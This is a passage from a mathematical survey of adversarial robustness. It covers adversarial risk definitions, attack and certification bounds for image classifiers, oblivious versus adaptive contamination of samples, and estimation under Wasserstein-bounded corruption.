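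R(ε) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h(x + δ), y) ]

The average runs over inputs and labels from the clean distribution. The adversary knows h and picks the worst change δ for each input separately. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversarial risk is the probability that the ball of radius ε around a random input contains a point that h labels incorrectly. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this probability. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 of 100 images, and an adversary can make it misclassify 20 of those 95. Its ordinary error is 5%, its adversarial risk is 25% and its robust accuracy is 75%.

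As under a W∞ budget, the adversary may change every input, but each by at most ε. The size of a change, ‖δ‖, depends on the choice of norm. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, consists of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. Two norms are common:

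- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. With ε = 8/255, the adversary can raise or lower all 3,072 numbers by up to 8 steps each.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can change one number by 127 steps, or all of them by about 2.3 steps each.

Neither of these balls contains the other. Shifting every colour value by 8 steps stays inside the ℓ∞ ball, but the change has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, which is well outside the ℓ2 ball. Changing one colour value by 100 steps stays inside the ℓ2 ball but is far outside the ℓ∞ ball. A claim of robustness therefore needs both a norm and a radius.

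### Three variants on a line

The formula above compares the answer on the altered input with the correct label of the original. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish this from two other definitions in the literature. Write c for the true labelling rule and x′ for the altered input. The attack succeeds if

- h(x′) ≠ c(x), in corrupted-instance risk (Gourdeau and colleagues call it "constant in the ball")
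- h(x′) ≠ c(x′), in error-region risk ("exact in the ball")
- h(x′) ≠ h(x), in prediction-change risk.

Suppose a laboratory sorts rods whose lengths are spread evenly between 10 and 11 millimetres. A rod is long if it measures at least 10.5 millimetres, but the trained classifier uses a threshold of 10.6. It misclassifies the rods between 10.5 and 10.6, which are 10% of the total. Let ε = 0.05 millimetres.

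An adversary who tampers with the gauge changes the reading but not the rod, so the correct label still depends on the original length. The classifier can fail on every rod from 10.5 to 10.65. It already misclassifies those below 10.6, and the adversary can push the readings of the others below 10.6. The corrupted-instance risk is 0.15.

If the adversary instead files or stretches the rod itself, the right answer can change too. The attack succeeds if the new length falls between 10.5 and 10.6, where the classifier is wrong. The adversary can bring any rod from 10.45 to 10.65 into this range, so the error-region risk is 0.20.

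Prediction-change risk is the fraction of rods for which the adversary can change the classifier's answer, regardless of the true label. These are the rods within 0.05 of the classifier's threshold, so the risk is 0.10. The last column of the table gives the risks for a perfect classifier, whose threshold is at 10.5.

| Variant | Threshold at 10.6 | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-instance risk | 0.15 | 0.10 |
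| Error-region risk | 0.20 | 0 |
| Prediction-change risk | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The perfect classifier has a positive corrupted-instance risk because some rods are so close to 10.5 that a small change to the reading makes a long rod look short. If the task is instead to decide whether a row of bits contains an even number of ones, a perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 against an adversary who can flip one bit, because flipping any bit changes the right answer.

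Error-region risk can also be larger than corrupted-instance risk. Suppose every rod is shorter than 10.5 but some are longer than 10.45, and the classifier's threshold is still 10.6. The adversary can't move any reading far enough to reach the threshold, so the corrupted-instance risk is 0. But the adversary can stretch some rods past 10.5, and the classifier will still classify them as short.

Prediction-change risk has a different weakness. A classifier that calls every rod long never changes its answer, so its risk is 0 even though it is wrong half the time. Diochnos and colleagues find a subtler case among rules that answer yes only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits and the learned rule checks those 4 and 96 others. On a random input, an adversary has to flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, so the rule looks very robust. But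 flipping about 2 bits on average is enough to make it wrong, because the true answer becomes yes while the learned rule still answers no.

According to Diochnos and colleagues, corrupted-instance and error-region risk are equal if no permitted change alters the true label. If the classifier is also right on every unaltered input, prediction-change risk equals them too. For example, suppose no rods have lengths between 10.4 and 10.6, and the others are still spread evenly. With the threshold at 10.6, the only vulnerable rods are those from 10.6 to 10.65, and all three risks are 0.0625.

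For image classifiers, the first condition is plausible when ε is small enough that people see no difference. Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. prefer error-region risk for theory because a perfect classifier should count as robust. Experiments nearly always use corrupted-instance risk because it requires only the original image's label, and nobody has labelled all the altered images.

### Measuring robust accuracy

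No one can check every point in a ball with 3,072 dimensions, so researchers bound robust accuracy from both sides. An attack searches the ball for an input that the network gets wrong. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how the loss responds to each pixel value, takes a small step that increases the loss, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. If the attack finds an error, the network is not robust on that image, but a better attack might still succeed where this one finds none, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

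A certificate is a proof that the ball contains no errors. One way to get certificates is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its outputs can change as the input changes. Suppose no class score can change by more than 10 per unit of distance, and "cat" leads the next class by 1. A change of size ε can shrink this lead by at most 20ε, so the answer must stay "cat" for any ε below 0.05. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of validation images for which a verifier proves robustness. This is a lower bound on the true share, because a verifier can fail to find a proof even when the network is robust.

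For instance, if a network still classifies 70 of 100 images correctly under attack and 45 of those are certified robust, its robust accuracy on the 100 images is between 45% and 70%. The attacks failed on the other 25 of those 70, but their robustness is unproven.

Researchers usually compare models using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. The table gives average accuracies in per cent. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

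| Benchmark and ball | Robust models, unaltered images | Robust models, under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 91.0 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. An adversary can therefore make it fail on about one image in four. Its accuracy on unaltered images is also 5.9 percentage points lower than that of the best unprotected model.

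The 75.28% is an upper bound, and a specialised attack might lower it. The model uses a method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced this method and also tested an attack designed to get around it. On a smaller network, this attack reduced accuracy more than ordinary PGD did, although the method still helped.

Further progress by scale alone seems to require far more computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes an earlier model by Bartoldson and colleagues that reached 74% after training on 300 million computer-generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their fitted trend levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls networks with bounded Lipschitz constants the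 "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radius.

### Errors in random noise

Adversarial examples seemed mysterious at first because networks that fail on them do well on ordinary images, and even on images with a lot of random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that even a small error rate on noisy images implies that some misclassified images lie much closer to the original.

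The argument is simplest for a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat surface. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of an image's n numbers. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and this part is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the noisy image crosses the boundary with probability r < 1/2, then the boundary's distance from the original image is

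d = −σΦ⁻¹(r)

With σ = 0.1 and r = 0.01, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. So a classifier that withstands 99% of random changes of about this length fails on a chosen change more than 20 times shorter.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula holds for them. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, they found the noise level at which the error rate was 1% and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to this error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

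They also apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every classifier. If the error rate in noise is r, then at least half of the noisy images are within −σΦ⁻¹(r) of an error. This bounds the distance to an error from noisy images, not from the original. For example, a classifier could be wrong only on images more than 5.7 away from the original. It would err on about 1% of noisy images, and a typical noisy image would be only about 0.16 from an error, but the original would be 5.7 away from one. The claim about clean images therefore depends on the experiments, which show that real networks do not behave like this. Both parts of the argument also assume that noise never changes an image's correct label.

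### Concentration of measure

Ford and colleagues could use an exact theorem because they chose the noise themselves. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, apply the same idea to the distribution of the inputs. A distribution is concentrated if every set that contains at least half the probability is close to nearly all the rest. Let α(ε) be the largest probability that can lie further than ε from such a set. Their theorem uses error-region risk and has two parts:

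- If the classifier's ordinary error is greater than α(ε), its adversarial risk at radius ε is greater than 1/2.
- If also α(ε′) ≤ γ, its adversarial risk at radius ε + ε′ is at least 1 − γ.

To prove the first part, let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and suppose the adversarial risk at radius ε is at most 1/2. Then the set S of inputs further than ε from E has probability at least 1/2. Every point of E is further than ε from S, so by the definition of α the probability of E is at most α(ε). This contradicts the assumption about the ordinary error. For the second part, the set of inputs within ε of an error now has probability greater than 1/2, so all but a fraction γ of the probability lies within ε′ of this set.

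Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1. For this distribution α(ε) = 1 − Φ(ε), which drops below 0.01 at ε = 2.33. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, an adversary who can move each input by 2.33 raises the error above 50%, and one who can move it by 4.66 raises it to at least 99%. A typical input has length 55, so these moves are about 4% and 8% of its length. In higher dimensions, typical inputs are longer but the moves stay the same size, so the relative change shrinks. Diochnos and colleagues had found similar numbers for random bits. With 10,000 bits per input, flipping about 117 is enough to raise the error from 1% to 50%, and flipping about 234 is enough to raise it to 99%.

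The theorem holds for every classifier with some error, regardless of training. But it assumes that the input distribution is concentrated, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether this is true of images. Suppose the inputs form two equally likely clusters with a wide gap between them. Expanding one cluster by any ε smaller than the gap doesn't reach the other, so α(ε) is at least 1/2, and the theorem gives no bound for a classifier with an error below 1/2. The theorem also proves only that nearby errors exist, and an adversary with limited computing power might not find them.

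Both results suggest that reducing ordinary error is necessary for robustness, yet adversarial training tends to make networks more robust and less accurate on clean images. Ford and colleagues point out that these observations are compatible, because test error may limit how robust a classifier can be, but current classifiers may still be far enough from that limit to gain robustness while losing accuracy.

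### Worst cases and typical cases

Adversarial risk counts an image as a failure if the network misclassifies even one point in its ball. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, argue that this can be misleading when nobody chooses the change deliberately. In their example, a network diagnoses diseases from scans that contain random equipment noise. One network might classify 80% of scans correctly under every small change but often fail on the rest under ordinary noise. Another network that is right under 95% of random changes overall would be safer for patients, even if an attacker could fool it on many more scans.

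They propose to replace the maximum with an average over a distribution of changes:

R_stat = E[ E[ L(h(x′), y) ] ]

The inner average is over random alterations x′ of the input x, and the outer one is over the clean data. In the rod example, the classifier's threshold is 10.6 and the gauge's error is uniformly distributed between −0.05 and 0.05 millimetres. The average risk is then 0.10, compared with a worst-case risk of 0.15. It equals the ordinary error because the gauge errors correct as many wrong answers as they cause.

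More recent experiments show how unusual the worst points can be. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, attacked ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. PGD with 20 steps caused an error on every image. Rossolini then drew random changes of the same size, with a slight bias in the direction PGD found. Before rescaling, the random part had a length of about 390 and the bias about 20. Only 3.1% of these changes caused an error.

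A much simpler single-step attack succeeded on 91% of the images, but similarly biased noise around its directions caused errors 14.4% of the time. The attack that succeeded more often therefore found less typical errors. Rossolini concludes that an attack's success rate alone is a poor guide to how a network will behave in random noise.

Computer security researchers reply that an attacker does not choose changes at random. If one change in a million fools a network, noise will rarely produce it, but an attacker who can calculate gradients may find it in 20 steps. They assume that the attacker knows enough about the network to search for errors and can control the pixel values precisely. Rossolini accepts worst-case analysis where there is such an attacker, and Wang and colleagues offer their measure as a complement to adversarial risk.

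In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained one network on images with random noise and another on PGD attacks, using changes of roughly 8/255 in both cases. On test images with random noise, the first network classified 92.4% correctly and the second 88.1%. Under a seven-step PGD attack, the first classified 0.2% correctly and the second 40.1%. Compared with training on noise, training on attacks lowered accuracy on noisy images by about 4 percentage points in this experiment and raised accuracy under attack by about 40.

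## Whether it matters that the adversary sees the sample

An adaptive adversary looks at the sample before changing it, while an oblivious adversary chooses its corruption before seeing the sample. An attacker who alters an image can see the image, but someone who corrupts a data set may not be able to see the rest of the data. Researchers disagree about how much this limits the damage.

In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues argue that seeing the sample gives the adversary extra power in some problems, contrary to what they describe as the conventional view in robust statistics. The conventional view holds for estimating the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian to within a distance α, which takes on the order of d/α² points whether or not the adversary sees the sample. If Canonne and colleagues are right about the other problems, keeping training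 data secret is a partial defence against people who try to poison it. Blanc and Valiant conclude from their own theorem that secrecy adds little protection.

### What the adversary gains by looking

Blanc and Valiant give a task in which seeing the sample helps the adversary a lot. The clean distribution is uniform over an unknown set of whole numbers between 1 and a million, and the statistician uses repeated values in the sample to estimate the size of the set. Among 10,000 draws, about 50 pairs match if the set contains all million numbers, and about 100 if it contains half of them.

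Suppose an adversary may delete a tenth of the data. An oblivious adversary can raise the chance that two draws match by a factor of at most 1/0.9, so it can turn 50 matches into at most 56. An adaptive adversary can see which points match, so it deletes one point from each matching pair and makes the rest of its 1,000 deletions at random. The statistician then has 9,000 different numbers in both cases and, if the set was itself chosen at random, can learn nothing about its size from them. In general, when the numbers run from 1 to M, the task requires on the order of √M points under oblivious deletion and M under adaptive deletion, up to logarithmic factors.

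An adaptive adversary can also make the points depend on one another, as when it turned fair coin tosses into all heads or all tails.

### Imitating an oblivious adversary

A coupling argument shows that an adaptive adversary can do almost everything an oblivious one can. Let p be the clean distribution and p* any distribution within total variation distance (1 − δ)η of it, for some small δ. The adaptive adversary modifies the sample using a coupling of p and p* that changes each point with probability at most (1 − δ)η, and stops if it reaches its limit of ηn changes.

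Unless it reaches the limit, the result is exactly a sample of independent draws from p*. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that the recipe calls for too many changes with probability at most

exp(−δ²ηn/(2 − δ))

With η = 0.1 and δ = 1/2, for example, the recipe calls for changing 5 points in 100 on average, and more than 10 about 1.2% of the time. With 1,000 points, the chance that it calls for changing more than 100 is below one in a billion. A procedure that withstands an adaptive adversary with budget η therefore also withstands an oblivious one with a slightly smaller budget. The disagreement is over whether the converse holds.

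### Two known distributions

For telling two known distributions apart, the converse holds too. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that, under Huber, subtractive and TV contamination,

n_oblivious((1 − δ)η) ≲ n_adaptive(η) ≲ n_oblivious((1 + δ)η)

Here n is again the sample complexity, and the hidden constants depend only on δ. The left half follows from the coupling.

The right half uses Huber's clipped test. Under TV contamination, let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest values that one observation can add to the test's total. An adaptive adversary replaces at most ηn points, so it can shift the total by at most ηnΔ. The test's thresholds are set for an oblivious adversary with budget (1 + δ)η. That adversary's best attack turns strong evidence for the true distribution into strong evidence against it, and each change shifts the total by exactly Δ. It makes (1 + δ)ηn changes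 on average, and almost always more than ηn in a large sample. The test withstands this attack, so it also withstands the adaptive one.

Seeing the sample helps the adversary little here because it knows in advance which outcomes favour which distribution. For the coins that land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.7, the adversary's best attack on the first coin is to turn tails into heads, and it doesn't matter which tails. With 100 tosses and η = 0.1, the majority test has an error sum of about 0.03 against the adaptive adversary and 0.04 against the oblivious one. The oblivious adversary does slightly more damage because it sometimes changes more than ten tosses.

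Even an adaptive adversary barely raises the sample complexity when its budget is small. To distinguish p from q, Vallinayagam and colleagues average (√p(x) − √q(x))/(√p(x) + √q(x)) over the sample. This quantity lies between −1 and 1, and its expected values under p and q differ by the squared Hellinger distance h². Replacing a share η of the points moves the average by at most 2η. If η is at most h²/8, at least half the gap remains, so the test needs only a constant factor more data than it would without an adversary.

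These bounds compare slightly different budgets, and the sample complexity can jump when η changes slightly. Near a jump, the two ends of the inequality can be far apart, so the theorem doesn't show how the adversaries compare at exactly the same η. The paper does show that the adaptive sample complexity also has jumps.

### Keeping a random part of a larger sample

In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), Blanc, Lange, Malik and Tan asked whether oblivious and adaptive adversaries are equivalent for every statistical task. They proved equivalence for adversaries that only add points and for statistical query algorithms. They also showed that if any conversion from oblivious to adaptive robustness works, then subsampling does. Blanc and Valiant later proved that subsampling always works on a finite domain.

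Suppose an algorithm needs n points and withstands an oblivious adversary. To withstand an adaptive adversary with the same η, the statistician collects a larger sample of m points. After the adversary corrupts it, the statistician keeps n of the m points at random and runs the original algorithm on them. The adversary sees all m points but doesn't know which ones the statistician will keep.

Subsampling cannot turn every adaptive attack into a single oblivious one. Suppose the tosses are all heads with probability one half and all tails otherwise. The same is then true of any subsample. But a mixture of oblivious adversaries can produce the same data by choosing at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. The algorithm's failure probability against a mixture is an average over the members, so it is no higher than against the worst member. It is therefore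 enough to show that the subsample always looks like data from some such mixture.

The proof sorts the corrupted data sets that the adversary might produce into groups, one for each member of the mixture. Within a group, the n kept points must look like independent draws, and the distribution they seem to come from must be within the oblivious adversary's budget. Two simple ways of grouping each meet only one of these conditions:

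- With one data set per group, the kept points are nearly independent draws from that data set. If n = 10 and m = 10,000, drawing with replacement would repeat a point only about 0.45% of the time, so it hardly matters that the statistician draws without replacement. But if the clean distribution is spread over far more than m values, a distribution on just m points is well outside the budget.
- With all data sets in one group, a randomly kept point has a distribution within the budget. But the points may depend on one another, as the coin tosses do.

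Blanc and Valiant choose a grouping in between. They reveal k of the corrupted points and group the data sets by the values of these points. In the coin example, one revealed toss is enough, since it shows whether the rest are heads or tails. For the general case, they use a strengthened version of the pinning lemma, by which revealing a few variables makes most small groups of the others nearly independent.

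The number of revealed points determines the cost. Let s be the largest number of values that a point can have after the adversary has dealt with it, and let τ be the permitted difference in the algorithm's behaviour. Making the kept points nearly independent takes k of order n² ln s/τ². There are then effectively about sᵏ groups, and keeping them within budget on average requires m to be of order n²k ln s/τ². Combining the two gives

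m of order n⁴(ln s)²/τ⁴

For an adversary who can only delete, s is 2, because each point is either kept or deleted. The bound then does not depend on the size of the domain. If the adversary can replace points with anything, s is the number of possible values. Going from 2 values to 256 multiplies the bound by 64, but the factor n⁴ matters much more. With n = 100, τ = 0.1 and s = 2, the formula gives about 500 billion points, ignoring the constant. The theorem shows that the adversaries differ by at most a polynomial factor in the sample size, but this guarantee requires far too many points for practical use.

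Some polynomial increase in sample size is unavoidable. For example, the number of samples needed to find the size of a set rises from √M to M, or from n to about n².

### Testing whether a mean is zero

The set-size task involves only deletion. Canonne and colleagues found a gap in a more standard problem, and it appears even if the adversary only adds points. The data come from a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the statistician must decide whether its mean is zero or has length at least α. Without corruption this takes on the order of √d/α² points, far fewer than the d/α² needed to estimate the mean. With corruption, the sample complexities are, up to logarithmic factors and for η somewhat smaller than α,

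Oblivious: max( √d/α², dη³/α⁴, min( d^(2/3)η^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dη/α² ) )

Adaptive: max( √d/α², dη²/α⁴ )

The adaptive formula comes from earlier work by Shyam Narayanan, one of the co-authors. The oblivious adversary here fixes its points in advance, but they may depend on each other. The table gives the formulas' values for α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimension d | No corruption | Oblivious | Adaptive |
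|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 215,000 | 1 million |
| 100 million | 1 million | 4.6 million | 100 million |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 10 billion | 1 trillion |

In the first row, the gap is a factor of about 5, which the ignored terms could easily outweigh. It grows to a factor of 1/η = 100 in the last row.

The usual test adds up all the points and measures the length of the sum. The squared length is about nd if the mean is zero and about nd + α²n² if the mean has length α, so the test checks for the excess. An adversary can hide the excess by adding points that lean against the sum of the good points, or fake it by adding points that lean along that sum.

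An adaptive adversary sees the direction of that sum. It can't line up its points perfectly, because the statistician would notice. But every large clean sample contains some group of ηn points that, by chance, partly align with or against the rest, and the adversary can imitate the most extreme group. This changes the squared length by about ηn^(3/2)√d. For the excess of α²n² to exceed this change, n has to be larger than dη²/α⁴, which is the second term in the adaptive formula.

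An oblivious adversary has to choose its points before this direction exists. In d dimensions, two independent directions have a correlation of only about 1/√d. If the adversary's points have normal size and unrelated directions, the same effect is only about n√(ηd), which is too small to matter once the sample is large enough for the test to work on clean data. An oblivious adversary that knows the true mean can still do harm by adding points that lean in the opposite direction to cancel the excess. These points increase the variance along the direction of the sum, so the test of Canonne and colleagues also checks that variance.

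Their test also has to preserve this advantage. Choosing the filter using the whole sample would make the surviving good points depend on the bad ones, so they choose it using one part of the sample and apply it to the other.

This filtering takes too long to be practical. Canonne and colleagues give a fast test that matches the adaptive formula, and they prove that no algorithm in the broad class of efficient methods called "low-degree" can do better, even under Huber contamination. This suggests that in this problem, only a statistician with unlimited computing time can benefit from the adversary not seeing the sample.

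### Turning deletion into addition

The gap can also be infinite. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) use Ben-David and colleagues' class of distributions with codes, in which the hidden set of numbers has probability b and its code has probability b². An adversary can defeat every learner by deleting the codes, but not by adding points without seeing the sample. Lechner and colleagues prove that an adaptive adversary, which sees the sample, can defeat every learner just by adding points.

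Suppose the hidden set is either a very large set, under distribution P, or a randomly chosen half of that set, under distribution Q. If the sample is small compared with the set, it probably contains no repeated numbers. Once an adversary has deleted the codes, the data then look the same in both cases. An adaptive adversary can get the same result by adding the code that a deletion would have removed in the other case:

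- If P is true, the sample contains P's code. The adversary picks a half of the large set that includes every number in the sample, and adds the code for that half.
- If Q is true, the sample contains Q's code. The adversary adds P's code.

In both cases, the learner sees the same kind of numbers and two codes that are each consistent with them. The total variation distance between P and Q is about b/2, so any answer is wrong by at least about b/4 in one of the cases. The adversary only needs a budget of order b², so the ratio of error to budget grows without limit as b shrinks.

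When P is true, the attack depends on seeing the sample. An oblivious adversary would have to choose the false half in advance, and about half of the numbers drawn from the large set would then fall outside that half. The learner needs only one such number to detect that the code is fake.

This attack also requires the adversary to know whether P or Q is true. Lechner and colleagues remove this requirement by having the adversary add k groups of codes. A random number u of these groups, from 0 to k, imitate P, and the rest imitate Q. Including the genuine codes, the learner sees u + 1 groups for P if P is true and u if Q is true. With k = 9, a learner that counts the groups can guess correctly at most 55% of the time. The adversary needs a budget k times as large to do this.

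### When looking helps

These results are compatible because they concern different problems. Blanc and Valiant's bound grows with the number of possible values, while Lechner and colleagues' hidden sets can be arbitrarily large. On a finite domain, a large enough sample would contain the repeated numbers that distinguish P from Q.

The difference between the two testing results comes from what the statistician knows. If Canonne and colleagues' statistician knew the direction of the possible mean, they could project the data onto it, leaving two known distributions on a line. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, about 7,000 points would be enough against either adversary, in any dimension. Because the statistician doesn't know the direction, the test has to rely on how the points happen to line up with one another, just as the set-size test relies on chance repeats. An adaptive adversary can see these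 patterns and tamper with them. Rescaling η doesn't remove the gap in this problem, since doubling η changes either formula by at most a factor of 8.

Mean estimation needs no extra samples to handle an adaptive adversary. It already requires d/α² samples, and whenever η is at most α, this is at least dη²/α⁴, which is enough against such an adversary.

Secrecy can therefore reduce the data needed for some tasks, but on a finite domain it saves at most a polynomial factor. The best exponent in Blanc and Valiant's theorem is unknown. They prove a bound of order n⁴, and the set-size task shows that no bound below about n² is possible. Canonne and colleagues conjecture a further gap in mean testing, between their oblivious adversary and Huber's, whose added points must be independent of one another. Proving it would require a test that needs only about max(√d/α², dη³/α⁴) points under Huber contamination.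 Vallinayagam and colleagues leave open whether, in more general testing problems, contamination models remain comparable after rescaling η.

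## Changing a few points a lot or every point a little

Whether or not they see the sample, the adversaries in the last section change a limited share of the data, and they may change it by any amount. Some errors take the opposite form. A gauge that has drifted out of adjustment misreads every rod, but only by a few hundredths of a millimetre. Counting wrong readings does not help here, because all of them are wrong. A Wasserstein budget suits this gauge better, because it limits how far the readings move on average and not how many of them move. Below, ρ is this budget, measured in W1 distance. (The same letter stood for a resilience bound earlier.)

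### Two budgets on ten points

In the earlier example of ten heaps of sand at 1, 2, …, 10, moving one heap far away was a small change in total variation and a large one in W1, and moving every heap slightly was the reverse. Now suppose the heaps are ten data points. With η = 0.1, an adversary can move one point anywhere. With ρ = 0.1, it can move the points by a total distance of 1, divided among them in any way.

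The table gives the most that each adversary can shift three statistics of these points.

| Statistic | Clean value | Largest shift with η = 0.1 | Largest shift with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.5 | unlimited | 0.1 |
| Median | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the squares | 38.5 | unlimited | 2.1 |

Under the W1 budget the median is more fragile than the mean, because an adversary can spend the whole budget on the few points in the middle. The same happens in a large sample from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. To raise the median from 0 to b, the adversary moves every reading between 0 and b up to b. The average distance moved, counting the readings that stay put, is

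∫₀ᵇ (b − x)φ(x) dx

This equals 0.1 at b = 0.72, so a W1 budget of 0.1 millimetres can shift the laboratory's median by 0.72 millimetres but its mean by only 0.1.

### Means, squares and regression

With unlimited data, the sample mean has a worst-case error of ρ, and no other estimator of the mean can do better. If ρ = 0.1, for example, an adversary can raise every reading of a 10-millimetre rod by 0.1 and lower every reading of a 10.2-millimetre rod by 0.1, so that the two sets of readings look the same.

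Estimating the second moment, or mean of the squares, is harder. W1 grows in proportion to the distance a point moves, but the point's square grows faster. Given a million readings and ρ = 0.1, an adversary can move one reading by 100,000 and leave the rest unchanged, which adds about 10,000 to the mean of the squares. In a larger sample, the adversary can move a single point farther, so the error can grow without limit.

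Zhu and colleagues show that an assumption on the clean data restores a guarantee. They assume that for some k > 2 the average of |v·X|ᵏ is at most σᵏ in every direction v, where v has length 1. Their estimator finds the distribution that satisfies this assumption and lies closest to the data, and returns its second moments. On unlimited data, its largest error in any direction is of order

min( σ², σ^(1 + 1/(k−1)) · ρ^(1 − 1/(k−1)) )

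For k = 3 the second term is σ^(3/2)√ρ, and for k = 4 it is σ^(4/3)ρ^(2/3). No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

A pair of distributions shows where the exponent comes from, here for k = 3 and σ = 1. One distribution always gives 0. The other gives 2.24 with probability 0.089 and 0 otherwise, so its third moment is 1. They are 0.2 apart in W1, so an adversary with ρ = 0.1 can turn either one into the distribution halfway between them. Their second moments are 0 and 0.45, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.22 for one of them. If ρ falls to 0.001, the adversary can use a rarer and more distant value, 22.4 with probability 0.00009, and the unavoidable error is still 0.022. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the error by only a factor of 10. With k = 2, a smaller budget would not reduce the error, which is why the assumption requires k > 2.

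The proof of the upper bound adapts the midpoint argument for total variation, in which two nearby distributions can both be turned into the same third distribution by deleting mass. Under W1, Zhu and colleagues replace deletion with squeezing, which moves points towards an average. They split the move from one distribution to the other into two stages. The first moves points towards some level, and the second moves points away from it. With the right level, both original distributions can reach the halfway distribution by moving points only towards its average. The moment assumption limits how much this squeezing can change the second moment.

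The error is at most of order σ², because the assumption caps the second moment. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the breakdown point under W1 as infinite in general, compared with 1/2 under total variation. On finite samples they must weaken the distance, because the W1 distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from shrinks only like n^(−1/d). They compare only the averages of v·x and of max(0, v·x − a), instead of the averages of all the functions that W1 covers. Ignoring constants, max(d/ρ², 1/ρ⁴) points are then enough for k = 3, which is about 10,000 points when d = 100 and ρ = 0.1.

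Linear regression, which predicts y by a weighted sum θ·x, also needs a limit on the length of θ. If the adversary shifts x by a small amount, the prediction changes by up to that amount times the length of θ. Zhu and colleagues prove that without a limit the error can be infinite, even if x is Gaussian and y contains no noise. With a limit R ≥ 1 and bounded third moments, the average squared prediction error exceeds the error due to noise by at most the order of σ^(3/2)R^(5/2)√ρ + R⁴ρ².

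### Both budgets at once

Real data can have both problems, for instance if a gauge has drifted and somebody has mistyped a few readings. In the combined model, the adversary first moves all the points by at most ρ on average, then replaces a share η of them with arbitrary values. In *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, Pittas and Pensia (2024) credit Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and David Tse with first proposing this model. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) gave the first efficient algorithms for it in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*.

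Small moves and outliers are each easy to handle alone. The statistician can return the sample unchanged if there are only small moves, and can use filtering if there are only outliers. But outliers ruin the unchanged sample, and filtering relies on the good points having bounded variance, which small moves can destroy. Pittas and Pensia give an example where the adversary moves two points by ρn/2 in opposite directions. With a million points and ρ = 0.1, each point moves by 50,000, and the variance in that direction rises by about 5,000.

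The solution is to treat the fraction η of points that moved furthest as outliers too. Each remaining point moved by at most ρ/η, since otherwise the average move would exceed ρ. Their average squared move is therefore at most (ρ/η) · ρ = ρ²/η. So any W1 change can be split into a change to a few points and a change that adds little variance.

In filtering, an excess variance of λ allowed the adversary to shift the mean by about √(ηλ). With λ = ρ²/η, this error is about ρ, so the small moves cause no more error than they would without outliers.

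Nietert and colleagues want to recover the whole clean distribution, measuring the error in W1. They also look at what remains of this error when they project the data onto k directions, choosing the worst k directions. With k = 1 the problem is about as hard as estimating the mean, and k = d gives the full W1 distance. If the clean covariance matrix has no eigenvalue above 1, the best achievable error on unlimited data is of order

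√(ηk) + ρ

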